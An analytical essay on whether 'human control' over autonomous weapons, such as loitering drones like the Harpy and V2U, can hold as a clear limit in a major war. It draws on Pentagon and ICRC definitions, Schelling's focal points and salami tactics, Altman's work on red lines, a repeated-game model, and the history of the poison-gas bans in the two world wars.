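# Whether human control over weapons is a clear enough line to hold in a major war

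## The question and the terms it depends on

Human control over weapons is the principle that people, not machines, should decide when and against what an armed force uses violence. Governments as far apart as Austria, Russia and the United States profess some version of it. They have not agreed on how much control is enough, which sets the principle apart from the older bans on particular weapons. A soldier who releases poison gas knows he is breaking a rule, but an officer who extends a drone's search from ten minutes to forty may not know whether he has broken one. The drone still carries the same warhead and searches for the same kind of vehicle, a human still launched it, and the officer's orders may set no limit below forty minutes.

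The difference matters most in a major war, in which large states commit most of their resources and fear losing. Jamming cuts the radio links to drones, attacks arrive faster than a person can assess them, there are too many machines for people to direct one by one, and trained operators run short. An army under that strain has reasons to loosen human control gradually. The question is whether a promise of human control would stop it from doing so.

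### Who selects the target

The usual definitions depend on whether a person or the weapon selects the target. The US Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after a person has switched it on, can select and attack targets without further input from an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) calls the first definition the "standard view" because humanitarian organisations, many governments and many scholars share it.

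Another set of terms describes the human as "in", "on" or "out of" the loop, meaning the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and striking it. The two sets of terms match fairly well.

A semi-autonomous weapon has a human in the loop and strikes only what a person has chosen. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition, or drone that circles over an area and then dives into its target, worked this way. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a human largely piloted it and gave up control only at the final dive, although its guidance could keep pursuing the selected target if the data link failed. Software in a semi-autonomous weapon may find and track possible targets, alert the operator to them, rank the selected ones and time the shot, so long as the operator decides which of them to engage.

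A human on the loop supervises a weapon that needs no approval to fire. The Pentagon calls such a weapon an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, meaning that its operator can end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that American warships carry against incoming missiles, works this way when its crew sets it to automatic. It detects, tracks and fires by itself, and the crew can order it to stop.

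When humans are out of the loop, nobody supervises the engagement. One such weapon is the Israeli Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s and attacks air-defence radars. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law, describes how it works in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). A crew can launch it into an area without knowing where any radar is. It orbits until it detects radar emissions, compares each signal with a stored library of hostile systems and dives on a match, breaking off if the radar stops emitting. People do part of the selection beforehand by judging that active enemy radars are lawful targets, assembling the library and setting how close a match must be. The weapon determines the rest, including which radar it hits. Russia's V2U drone, in use since February 2025, reportedly also selects its own targets, from a wider range, using artificial intelligence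 to identify them where jamming has cut off any operator.

In such a case, a commander gives up foresight. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) writes in its position paper on autonomous weapons that the user cannot determine in advance who or what the weapon will strike, or exactly when or where.

Lundgren and Wood point out that missile interceptors and radar-seeking missiles have met the standard definition of an autonomous weapon for decades, and that even landmines meet it (the Pentagon leaves mines out of its directive). A ban on everything that fits the definition would therefore cover equipment that armed forces have long relied on. Many governments instead look for a line between autonomous weapons they can accept and ones they cannot.

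### Where the categories blur

A weapon can change class in this scheme without any change to its hardware. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, because they can carry out a whole mission alone while a person supervises. Yet in a 2023 interview cited by Just Security, the company's chief executive said an operator still had to approve or abort each engagement. The drone was therefore being used as a semi-autonomous weapon, though new settings and a new procedure could make it an autonomous one.

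Officials disagree about which of these facts should count. The American definition of a semi-autonomous weapon depends on what the weapon "is intended" to engage. Diplomats negotiating in Geneva in September 2026 took a different approach. According to an unofficial United Nations transcript, the chair of their expert group said that their description of lethal autonomous weapons depends on what a system can do, regardless of what it was designed for. A drone like the Altius would seem to qualify as autonomous under that description even if a human approved every shot, as long as it could fire without approval.

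Groups of targets raise a different problem. An operator who picks out a particular formation of enemy tanks has selected a target in the Pentagon's sense, but one who picks a model of tank has not, because a type is not a "specific target group". The Geneva chair drew the same distinction, between a formation that the attackers have identified and a category within which the system chooses. The distinction is harder to apply once the targets move. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones then search the area for single tanks that seem to belong to the old formation, it is unclear whether they are still attacking what a human selected. The delay has made the attack more autonomous, even though the orders and the code are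 unchanged.

A government can also avoid the problem by defining "autonomous" narrowly. British military doctrine of 2017 reserved the word for systems able to understand "higher-level intent and direction", a demanding test, and the defence ministry could then state that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. Under that definition, a military could deny that its Harpy drone was an autonomous weapon, though it would have to admit it under the standard definition. Lundgren and Wood suspect the British wording had a political purpose, and a later British document has softened it.

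### Bright lines, graded standards and slippage

A bright line is a rule that can be applied without judging matters of degree, so any breach is clear. "No gas" is the usual example. Governments have argued over what counts as a chemical weapon, but once they have settled that, a small release breaks the rule as surely as a large one. A graded standard requires a judgment of degree each time someone applies it. Examples include the American formula, "appropriate levels of human judgment", and "meaningful human control", which many campaigners and governments prefer.

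Armies can loosen human control over a weapon in at least three respects, and they can loosen it in one without changing the others.

The engagement window is the time and area within which a weapon may attack without a new human decision. A longer window can let the weapon reach more territory. A drone that cruises at 100 kilometres an hour can get about 17 kilometres from its launcher in ten minutes and about 67 in forty, which makes the area within its reach sixteen times as large. The scene also has more time to change after a person last looked at it. The American directive requires weapons to finish an engagement within a set time and area, but it ties both limits to the intentions of the commander and operator and gives no figure, so an officer who intends a forty-minute window complies on that point.

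A weapon's target class is the kinds of object or person it is allowed to attack on its own. The class might at first include only active air-defence radars, which emit recognisable signals and seldom resemble anything civilian. As it expands to tanks, then to military trucks, then to any truck near the front, the targets become steadily harder to tell from civilian objects.

Supervision means that a human watches a weapon operate and has the time, information and power to stop it. All three can diminish while the person remains at the screen. Just Security quotes Anduril's description of "teams of low-cost autonomous systems under the command of a single human operator". An operator who divided attention evenly among twenty drones would have three seconds per minute for each.

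Slippage happens when a limit is loosened in steps, none of which is generally recognised as a breach. It can happen even when everyone acts in good faith. If a ten-minute limit was acceptable last month, a twelve-minute limit is hard to object to, and an officer who later proposes fifteen will compare it with twelve. In an advocacy paper, the ICRC (2026) asked governments to directly restrict target types, geographic scope, duration and scale. These restrictions would replace a general judgment about control.

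### The law that already applies

The laws of war apply to attacks with any weapon. Attackers must target only combatants and military objects (distinction), refrain if they expect civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage (proportionality), and do everything feasible to verify the target and spare civilians (precautions). "Excessive" and "feasible" are matters of degree too, so soldiers have long worked under standards without sharp cutoffs.

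The ICRC and Sari disagree about how these duties apply to a weapon that finds its own target. According to the Lieber Institute article, the ICRC holds that the attack begins when the user activates the weapon, and that the user must be satisfied at that moment that every strike it might make, throughout its area and period of operation, will be lawful. Sari objects that the duty to verify concerns the particular thing about to be hit. A commander may know that mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets and still not know whether the object a sensor has just found is a launcher or a civilian van. That can be checked only after launch, and in an autonomous weapon the machine does the checking. If the weapon operates for forty minutes instead of ten, the officer must vouch for a longer period of possible strikes under the ICRC's view, and the machine has more chances to misidentify a target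 under Sari's. Neither view specifies a number of minutes after which the attack becomes unlawful.

Governments have discussed new rules mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which was adopted in 1980 and took effect in 1983. *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, a page by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), says the treaty's purpose is to ban or restrict weapons that cause unnecessary suffering to combatants or strike civilians indiscriminately. According to UNMAS, the UN's mine-action service, the main text holds only general provisions, and the bans and restrictions are in separate protocols so that the parties can add one when a new kind of weapon appears. They have not added one for autonomous weapons. The CCW's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a few determined states can block a text that most of the others want. At the review conference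 of November 2026, the parties gave their expert group two years to draft an instrument and put off deciding whether it would be legally binding, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

### Three questions

Whether human control can restrain armies at war depends on three questions, and a rule might pass on one and fail on another.

**Is the line clear enough to be agreed on?** Enemies at war can seldom negotiate, so each has to guess where the other expects the limit to lie, and some limits are easier to guess than others. States can agree on a phrase without agreeing on the limit it sets. On 4 September 2026, the expert group adopted by consensus a report that included a requirement of human control and judgment. Türkiye stated for the record that such references do not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's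 use. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records that, at a preparatory meeting days later, Russia held that states should choose their own forms and methods of control. A graded standard may still be clear at its extremes, and perhaps that is enough. Few officers would say that a weapon left to hunt through a city unsupervised for a week was under close control.

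Whether the line holds depends partly on whether its crossing is visible to the enemy, who might retaliate, and to commanders and legislators at home, who might object. From the ground, a drone that dives on a truck looks much the same whether or not a person approved the strike. A 2021 UN report described the possible use of autonomous weapons in Libya's civil war, including the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone. Some analysts concluded that it had attacked retreating forces with no data link to an operator, and so had been fully autonomous; its manufacturer disputed this. Flight records might settle such a dispute, but the side that launched the drone is the one likely to hold them.

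**Would anyone respond?** Much restraint in war rests on reciprocity. Each side holds back because the other does and would answer a breach in kind. This works if both sides expect to be worse off without the restraint. If looser human control helps whichever army adopts it, the enemy may gladly copy the change, and the prospect of being copied deters only an army that expects the enemy to gain more from it. A legislature could also respond by withholding money or passing a stricter law, but it would have to learn of the change in time and be willing, in the middle of a war, to bind its own forces more tightly than the enemy binds its own.

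## How a line can restrain two enemies at war

Enemies at war can still want some of the same things. Each side may want its captured soldiers to survive, or prefer that neither side gas the other's troops. No court will enforce an agreement on such things during the war, and the two governments may have stopped talking. The American economist Thomas Schelling explained how they could still settle on a limit, and why they would have trouble agreeing on one that was a matter of degree.

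### Bargaining without talking

Adversaries can bargain silently as well as by making offers aloud. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, described tacit bargaining as adversaries watching and interpreting each other's behaviour, each aware that the other is doing the same. He later used the Korean War as an example in *Arms and Influence* (1966), which is excerpted at length in Isegoria's blog post *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026). The United States did not bomb across the Yalu River into China, and its enemies did not bomb the vital area around Pusan in South Korea. Each side showed what it would accept by what it attacked and what it left alone.

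It is hard for both sides to arrive at the same limit, because each has to guess which one the other has in mind, knowing that the other is guessing too. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) tested this kind of problem on a small and, as he admitted, unscientific sample. He asked people to imagine having to meet someone in New York City without having agreed on a place or an hour. More than half chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. When he asked pairs to name the same side of a coin, 36 people said heads and 6 said tails.

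Such an answer is a focal point, an option that people settle on without negotiating because each expects the other to find it obvious. It has to stand out, preferably in a way that no other option does. Most of Schelling's players went to the house when the map had one house and many crossroads, but to the crossroads when it had many houses and only one crossroads.

Focal points also work between rivals. In one puzzle, players took the roles of two opposing commanders, who each wanted as much land as they could occupy without a battle. Each had to send troops to a line without knowing the other's orders, and the troops would clash if the lines overlapped or left a gap. Fourteen of the 22 players on one side drew their line along the river, and so did 14 of their opponents. Among the remaining players, only one of the 56 possible pairings matched. Even if the river divides the land unfairly,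 the commander with the worse share has no other line on which he can expect agreement.

Extra information can make a focal point less obvious. Schelling asked pairs of players with incomes of $100 and $150 to split a $25 tax without conferring, and most proposed $10 and $15, in proportion to income. When he added details about family size and spending habits, most players chose an even split instead, seemingly because the new facts made the income ratio stand out less. An enemy may have similar trouble guessing where officers will stop under a standard that has them weigh the target, the terrain, the length of the flight and the operator's training. Each factor is reasonable, but together they suggest many possible limits, and the enemy may fall back on a cruder assumption, such as that there is no limit.

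### "No gas" and "some gas"

Schelling concluded that enemies who cannot talk freely usually need terms that differ from the alternatives in kind rather than degree. His example was poison gas, which the European armies largely kept off the battlefield in the Second World War. He thought they held back because each side expected the other to retaliate with gas.

One side could have tried instead to establish that some gas was acceptable, perhaps only against soldiers, only in defence, or only after a warning. Schelling allowed that such rules could make sense and that some might even have been fairer to both sides. But they would have left the enemy with much more to work out than "no gas" does. An enemy who saw a gas shell land in a trench could not have told which of these rules the gunners were following or what they would do next.

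A similar problem arises when a negotiator retreats. In Schelling's example, someone who has demanded 60 per cent of a sum and comes down to 50 can plausibly stop there. If he comes down to 49, the other side will expect him to keep conceding, because nothing distinguishes 49 from 48. An officer who defends an engagement window of twelve minutes, when the old limit was ten, has much the same problem, because nothing distinguishes twelve minutes from thirteen.

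Numbers can still serve as limits if both sides know them. The thirty-eighth parallel in Korea was an arbitrary line that happened to be on everyone's map, and Schelling thought both sides were strongly drawn to stop there. A treaty can supply such a line in advance, even when nobody can enforce the treaty. Schelling made this point about the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which outlawed chemical agents in war. He thought the protocol gave armies an agreement they could keep if they chose, though it did not explain why they held back. A published limit of ten minutes could conceivably serve the same purpose for drones, but the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" does not specify a point at which to stop.

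The first exception to an all-or-none rule makes the next one easier. In the chapter that Isegoria excerpts, Schelling asks why an army that had used ten nuclear weapons would stop before eleven, or why it would spare bridges once it had bombed airfields. Each new target would seem almost as compelling as the last. Officials who objected could no longer say their country did not do such things. They would have to argue that this particular bridge was not worth bombing.

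The enemy's expectations would change as well, and Schelling thought such expectations gave a limit its authority. He warned that the main inhibition on using nuclear weapons in a limited war might disappear after the first use. Other rules could also weaken, because an enemy who had seen one limit fail would have less reason to rely on the rest.

Schelling argued that a limit need not follow a physical difference. He was answering contemporaries who said that a small nuclear weapon was just another form of artillery, so a special rule for it made no sense. He pointed out that the land a hundred miles inside the Soviet border looked much like the land a hundred miles outside it, yet everyone understood that crossing the border would change a war. Nuclear weapons were different because of a tradition of not using them, which governments could strengthen or weaken. He thought test-ban talks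 would strengthen it and using nuclear explosives to move earth would weaken it.

His answer also meets an objection to rules about autonomy, namely that a missile does the same damage whether a person or a computer picked the target. Two armies could still treat the choice as a dividing line, but they would lack a tradition of doing so. Because navies already rely on automatic guns and missile interceptors, a rule of "no autonomous weapons" would need exceptions from the start, and defining each exception could reopen questions of degree.

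Schelling thought his theory showed where to look for a limit, but not how likely enemies were to find one. On that question, he wrote, two facts were more persuasive than all his analysis: the Korean War had stayed limited, and armies had not used gas in the Second World War.

### From a shared limit to a response

A focal point gives both sides the same limit, but it restrains them only if a breach is risky. For that, the other side has to see what happened, accept that it was a breach and respond.

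Enemies do not need inspectors to see whether the other side is keeping to a line. In the late 1950s the nuclear powers stopped testing weapons for a time without a formal agreement or any right to inspect each other. In a 1960 essay, *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (reprinted in 2005), Schelling judged that they had probably kept to the moratorium, except perhaps for the tests that were easiest to disguise. He thought each side would probably have resumed if the other had. But a new setting in a drone's software may be easier to hide than a nuclear test.

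Even when the other side sees an act, it may not accept that the act broke a rule. States exploit this by probing, as Schelling explains in *The Art of Commitment*, another chapter of *Arms and Influence*. A state stops a convoy or flies over a border, and if anyone objects, it blames an accident or an unauthorised subordinate. If nobody objects, it repeats the act and comes to treat it as a right. A bright line leaves fewer excuses. When all gas is banned, gunners who fire a gas shell can still call it a mistake, but they can hardly argue that the amount was appropriate. Under a graded standard, such as sufficient human control, a government can admit all the facts and still maintain, perhaps sincerely, that it met the standard.

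The last step is the response when one side crosses the line. In a passage that Isegoria reproduces, Schelling distinguishes two reasons for responding. A country may step up its own effort because the enemy's move has put it at a disadvantage. He thought China entered the Korean War mainly for this reason, to keep the American army from conquering all of Korea. Or a country may want to punish the enemy for breaking a rule. In late 1964, Syrian artillery that had often shelled Israeli outposts fired on civilians, and Israel replied with aircraft instead of its usual ground fire. Schelling had heard that the Israelis did this partly to answer one serious break in routine with another.

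An army may loosen human control over its drones because the enemy's drones are winning, or to punish the enemy for loosening control first. If it is only trying to keep up, it has no reason to tighten control again when the enemy does. Only punishment gives the enemy a reason to return to the old limit, because the army can offer to stop if the enemy does. But the enemy may not be able to tell which motive the army has.

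### How clear the line has to be

A repeated game, a common tool for studying bargains that nobody can enforce, can combine these steps. In this game, the war is a series of periods. When both sides keep to the limit in a period, each receives a payoff of R. A side that cheats receives T and can cheat again in the next period if the other side has not recognised the breach. If the other side has recognised it, restraint collapses and both receive P in every later period. Cheating gives the highest payoff in the short run and collapse gives the lowest, so T is greater than R and R is greater than P.

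Two more quantities matter. The first, δ (delta), is the weight, between 0 and 1, that a government gives to the next period compared with the present one. It is low for a government that fears defeat within weeks. The second, q, is the probability that the other side recognises a breach in any given period. It equals the chance that the other side sees the act multiplied by the chance that it then accepts the act as a breach.

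A side that always keeps to the limit receives R now, δR in the next period, δ²R in the one after that and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). Let V be the value of cheating in every period until the other side notices. Then

V = T + δ[qP/(1 − δ) + (1 − q)V]

The cheater collects T at once. With probability q, it then faces collapse, which is worth P/(1 − δ). With probability 1 − q, nobody has noticed and it can start again. Solving for V gives

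V = [(1 − δ)T + δqP] / [(1 − δ)(1 − δ + δq)]

Restraint is at least as good as cheating if R/(1 − δ) ≥ V. Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ)(1 − δ + δq) and collecting terms leaves

δq(R − P) ≥ (1 − δ)(T − R)

The left side reflects what the cheater stands to lose later, allowing for the chance that nobody notices, and the right side reflects what it gains now. The same condition applies to a government that plans to cheat only once.

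If R = 3, T = 4 and P = 1, restraint holds when q is at least (1 − δ)/(2δ). These payoffs are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. At δ = 0.9, the threshold is about 0.06, so a small risk of exposure is enough. At δ = 0.6, it is about 0.33.

The wording of the rule affects q. Suppose the enemy sees half of all breaches. Under a bright line, it might accept 95 per cent of those as breaches, which makes q about 0.48. Under a graded standard, it might accept only 20 per cent, which makes q 0.10. The table compares the two.

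| Weight of the future (δ) | Smallest q that sustains restraint | Bright line (q ≈ 0.48) | Graded standard (q = 0.10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.06 | holds | holds |
| 0.8 | 0.13 | holds | fails |
| 0.6 | 0.33 | holds | fails |
| 0.4 | 0.75 | fails | fails |

On these numbers, vague wording does no harm while both governments are patient. A graded standard could work for years in peacetime, or in a small war, and then fail in a large one without any change in its text. A bright line lasts longer under pressure, but it also fails if governments care too little about the future. Below δ = 1/3, even the certainty of exposure would not deter a breach.

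The result also depends on R being greater than P, meaning that both sides must prefer mutual restraint to a war in which neither holds back. This is plausible for gas if each side expects the enemy's gas to harm it more than its own gas helps it. It is less certain for human control, since an army that gains from loosening control may not mind if the enemy does the same. If R is not greater than P, no value of q satisfies the condition, so clearer wording would not help.

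### Salami tactics

The calculation treats a breach as a single act of fixed size, but a government can also wear a limit down through a series of small breaches. Schelling called this "salami tactics" and suspected that a child had invented them. In his example from *The Art of Commitment*, a child told to stay out of the water sits on the bank and puts his feet in. If his parents allow that, he stands up, since no more of him is wet than before. Then he wades at the same depth, then goes a little deeper, and before long they are calling to him not to swim out of sight.

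Schelling explains that every commitment has a threshold below which nobody will act on it. No country starts a war because a few drunken soldiers wandered over its border. If offences range continuously from small to large, an intruder can deliberately erode the commitment by starting below the threshold and increasing the offence so gradually that no single step provokes a response.

In the model, a smaller step is less tempting but may also be harder to recognise. Suppose a step brings a tenth of the full gain, so that T is 3.1 instead of 4. At δ = 0.6, the q needed for restraint then falls from 0.33 to about 0.03, because the step is hardly worth the risk. But q itself, the chance that anyone recognises the step, may fall even further. If q reaches zero, the step is worth taking however small the gain, and ten such steps bring the whole gain.

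The model also leaves out the harm that responding does to the victim. In the model, a recognised breach automatically ends all restraint. If a small breach lowers the victim's payoff from 3 to 2.9, while a collapse would lower it to 1, the victim would do better to tolerate the breach, and an enemy who understands this has little to fear. A milder reply, such as adding the same two minutes to the search time of the victim's own drones, would be more believable, but it would also help to move the limit.

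Salami tactics sometimes fail. Schelling thought that the Soviet Union had used them in Cuba for a long time before it found that American patience had a limit. He also suggested that the Korean War may have begun as an incident its planners hoped was too small to bring in the United States. He advised that a country that cannot answer every small breach might gain from a reputation for answering one unpredictably and out of proportion. That would make each breach riskier, but the country would still have to detect some of them.

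### Weak points in red lines

Dan Altman, an American political scientist, has studied how states get around each other's limits. His lecture slides *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence* (2018) compare three ways for an armed criminal to get a rich man's wallet. The criminal can shoot the man and take it, threaten him until he hands it over, or grab it and bet that the man will not fight to get it back. The third is a fait accompli, a limited gain that one side takes in the hope that the other will give way. Altman counted 36 island seizures since 1918, only one of which, in the Falklands, had led to war.

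States look for gains that do not clearly cross a line. Altman (2015), in *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, examined the Berlin blockade of 1948–49, the Cuban missile crisis and every land grab since 1918. He concluded that governments in a crisis often put more effort into finding ways to "advance without attacking" than into proving they are willing to fight. Two-thirds of the land grabs targeted a grey area, either an uncertain border or an island awkwardly placed between two countries. That figure alone does not show how much a grey area raises the risk of a land grab, because it leaves out the grey areas that nobody seized. But Altman found that grabs in such places were more likely to succeed without provoking a war.

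Altman's work identifies four weaknesses in red lines, and limits on autonomous weapons can have any of them:

- **Arbitrary.** Nothing sets the line apart from the points on either side of it. A ten-minute engagement window has this problem, unless both sides already treat ten minutes as special.
- **Imprecise.** The two sides cannot tell exactly where the line lies, as with "appropriate" or "meaningful" control.
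- **Incomplete.** The line leaves a way around. A limit on flight time, for example, does not stop an army from widening the target class.
- **Unverifiable.** The other side cannot tell whether anyone has crossed the line, as when a drone strikes and only its owner knows whether a person approved the target.

Clear wording helps more with imprecision than with verification or loopholes. The rule "A human must approve every target" is fairly precise, but an enemy may have no way to check whether it is being followed, and an operator who approves targets faster than he can look at them arguably complies.

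A government that fixes one of these weaknesses may expose another. *Red Lines in Nuclear Nonproliferation* (Altman and Miller, 2017) compares several places to draw a line against a state that wants nuclear weapons, including enriching uranium, building a weapon and testing one. It examines what a determined state could still do under each. A line at testing, for example, is fairly easy to monitor, but it lets the state do everything short of a test. A line at enrichment comes earlier but also covers civilian programmes.

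Altman warns that a clear public declaration is "no panacea" and often prefers tripwires, such as the Western troops in Berlin during the Cold War. An invader could not have taken the city without fighting them, and so could not have pretended that nothing had happened. It is hard to think of a tripwire for human control, because an army can shorten its operators' time to decide without having to fight anyone to do it.

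Most of Altman's evidence comes from states that wanted to make gains without starting a war. Armies in a major war are already fighting, so they have less to lose if the enemy catches them crossing the line. States probably still look for grey areas in wartime, but his figures for how often this succeeds may not apply.

### Misread signals

All of this assumes that enemies can understand each other's conduct. Lawyers, Guns & Money (2005), a politics blog, argues that Schelling was badly wrong about this. In its example, an air force destroys a quarter of Hanoi and spares the rest. The North Vietnamese are supposed to conclude that the United States could destroy the whole city but does not want to, and that they should stop provoking it. They might equally conclude that the Americans were cruel, or that the Americans could not have destroyed more.

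The objection applies most strongly to signals of degree. A quarter of a city has no obvious meaning, for much the same reason that "some gas" does not. An enemy can more easily notice that a weapon has never been used. Schelling himself saw that the audience might miss the point of a carefully measured act. In a passage that Isegoria reproduces, he wrote that nearly everyone admired how well the limited American air strikes on North Vietnam fitted the Tonkin Gulf incident of August 1964, except possibly the North Vietnamese and the Chinese, whose opinion mattered most. Historians have since concluded that the attack that prompted the strikes almost certainly never took place.

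Mistakes like that one can destroy restraint that both sides want to keep, and the simple model leaves them out. Suppose that in each period there is a 5 per cent chance that one side will mistake the other's good conduct for a breach. Restraint would then last 20 periods on average, even if nobody cheated. It would also be less valuable to each side, so cheating would be more tempting. At δ = 0.9, with the same payoffs as before, the smallest q that sustains restraint would rise from about 0.06 to about 0.13. Vague wording can make it easier for a cheat to deny a real breach and for a nervous enemy to see one that did not happen.

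Governments also keep limits for reasons unrelated to the enemy. Commanders may not trust a drone near their own troops, officers may fear prosecution, and allies may threaten to withhold weapons. In the model, such deterrents reduce T. If a government loses 1 per period at home by breaching a limit, cheating no longer gives it an advantage, and restraint holds even when the enemy sees nothing. A graded standard could survive this way if the people who impose the penalty can find out what the army is doing. Unlike an enemy, lawyers, auditors and legislators can demand to see the army's orders and flight records.

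## What gas and other banned weapons show about clear lines

Schelling's theory relies heavily on one case, the absence of gas from the battlefields of Europe in the Second World War. Governments had also banned gas before the First World War, in terms that looked clear enough, but that ban broke down within a year of the war's outbreak. If clarity makes restraint last, the theory still has to account for why restraint failed in the first war but held in the second.

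### The ban that failed in 1915

At The Hague in 1899, governments agreed not to fire projectiles whose purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas. Few armies had such projectiles at the time. The American law professor Sean Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, quotes the political scientist Richard Price, who thought the declaration unusual because it came closer to an absolute ban than to a rule that protected civilians from gas shells but tacitly allowed their use against soldiers. The United States withheld its support, partly because nobody yet knew what the shells would do.

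The declaration covered only projectiles, which left a gap. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, by the American defence analysts Scharre and Lamberth (2022), traces how armies got around the declaration. In August 1914 French troops threw tear-gas grenades, which French police had already used, but the gas dispersed in the open air. In October the Germans fired 3,000 projectiles filled with an irritant at British troops, without effect. In January 1915 they fired 18,000 tear-gas shells at the Russians, but the gas liquefied in the cold. On 22 April, German soldiers near Ypres opened 5,730 cylinders by hand and let the wind carry 170 tons of chlorine towards the Allied trenches. The cloud killed or injured about 6,000 French troops.

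Britain and France protested that the attack was illegal. Germany replied, correctly, that the declaration banned only gas in projectiles, but its gunners had already fired gas shells twice. A few months later the British released chlorine from cylinders at Loos, where the wind blew some of it back over their own lines. Both sides were soon firing gas shells and had stopped pretending to respect the declaration.

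Germany used the wording as its excuse, but Scharre and Lamberth do not think it was the main cause. By the spring of 1915 the armies were stuck in their trenches, and nobody knew whether gas might get them out. Germany also feared that France would use it first. The French grenades had encouraged that fear, and mistaken American newspaper reports of a French poison-gas shell may have too.

### A promise not to go first

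The Geneva Protocol of 1925 closed the gap by banning the use of poisonous gases in war, regardless of how they were delivered. Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared that they would no longer be bound by it if an enemy broke it. In *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* (1994), the political scientist Jeffrey Legro therefore describes it as a ban on first use. The protocol did not stop countries from making or storing gas, and during the Second World War Britain, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States each held tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas.

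Britain and Germany promised each other at the start of the war not to use gas first. Apart from a few isolated incidents, the armies fighting in Europe did not use it in battle, although Germany murdered enormous numbers of people with gas in its death camps.

The line did not hold elsewhere. Italy used gas against the Ethiopians in 1936 and Japan used it in China, according to EuropeNow's *Holding Their Breath* (2024), a review of a book by the historian Marion Girard Dorsey. Italy had ratified the protocol, while Japan had signed but not ratified it. The rule was just as clear in Ethiopia as in France, so its clarity cannot explain why an army would gas Ethiopians but not Europeans. An obvious difference is that neither Ethiopia nor China could retaliate with gas.

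### Why armies held back

Fear of reprisal fits that pattern well, and the records contain some direct evidence of it. In 1942 British officers had little doubt that Japan was using gas in China. According to Legro, the British army thought it best to ignore this, because retaliation might lead Japan to use gas in India, which was vulnerable. Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* cites James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991. Morrow found that when one side violated the laws of war, the other almost always did too.

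But breaches of the gas rule did not spread in this way. In 1939 Polish troops defending a bridge at Jasło used mustard gas and caused several German casualties, some fatal. The German command assumed, correctly but on little evidence, that the Polish high command had not ordered it. The German foreign ministry wanted to use the incident for propaganda, but General Halder stopped it. In the summer of 1941 German commanders received five reports of Soviet gas attacks, and twelve of their soldiers had mustard-gas wounds. The commanders conceded that the Soviets might have dropped a single gas bomb, but took no further action.

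The Allies were just as anxious to avoid a gas war. In December 1943 German bombers attacked the Italian port of Bari and hit an American ship carrying 2,000 mustard-gas bombs. According to Legro, the dead included about 1,000 civilians as well as soldiers, many of them poisoned by the air and water. The Allies censored the medical reports and tried to keep the cause secret. At Anzio a German shell struck an Allied store of chemical weapons, and a cloud drifted towards the German lines. The Allied commander told his German counterpart that it was an accident, and the German commander believed him.

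In the repeated game described earlier, a recognised breach ends restraint for good. These commanders saw breaches, or apparent breaches, and chose not to treat them as breaches. The all-or-none rule may have made this easier. After a single cloud of gas, each side could watch for a second and, when none came, conclude that the rule still held.

Fear of reprisal also doesn't explain the last months of the war well. A government facing destruction has little future to protect, so under this model Germany should have used its gas in 1945. Instead it gave its chemical stocks top priority on scarce transport, partly to avoid any incident that the Allies might take as a pretext. Legro cites another scholar, Frederic Brown, who suggests that Hitler may have ordered gas attacks near the end and that officers and officials did not carry them out. If so, the restraint came from them rather than from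 the government.

Legro's own explanation is military culture, an armed service's settled beliefs about how to fight. British army officers disliked gas because it complicated the battlefield and brought civilian chemists into it. The air force wanted to fill its bombers with explosives and incendiaries. German doctrine depended on fast movement, but gas clogged supply lines and produced casualties who needed a lot of care. Legro compared gas with two limits that collapsed in the same war, on submarine attacks against merchant ships and on the bombing of cities, and argued that accidents led to escalation where a service already favoured that way of fighting. Culture matched the outcome in all seven cases he compared, and the rival theories he tested did worse. But seven cases is a small sample, and Legro judged both the cultures and the outcomes with his theory in mind.

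His best evidence may be from 1944. India was no longer in danger by then, so the strategic reason for ignoring Japan's use of gas had gone, but the British chiefs of staff still refused to accept the evidence of it.

Culture is hard to separate from low military value, since an army that sees little use for a weapon is unlikely to plan around it. Scharre and Lamberth think low value was the main reason gas use differed between the two world wars. Gas killed about 90,000 people in the first, less than 1 per cent of the dead, and seldom killed troops with protective equipment. By 1939 commanders knew that it would not transform a battle. Even when Britain planned to use gas against a German invasion, it chose captured ports, where the dockworkers would have no protection, over the beaches, where explosives would work better.

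Legro disagrees about what armies believed. He writes that all the participants thought gas had significant military value, and quotes a British assessment of trials in December 1939 that called it "a potential weapon of great value". The head of German chemical warfare thought a surprise gas attack would give the attacker an advantage. The two accounts are compatible if gas was useful for certain tasks but unlikely to decide a campaign. A commander could then see some gain in using it but still think the gain too small to justify being gassed in return.

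Germany was also poorly prepared. *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?* (Legro, 2000) adds that many of Germany's newest agents were not in deliverable form when the war began, that raw materials were running short, and that early victories with ordinary weapons made gas seem less necessary. None of this explains why Britain and the United States left their large stocks unused.

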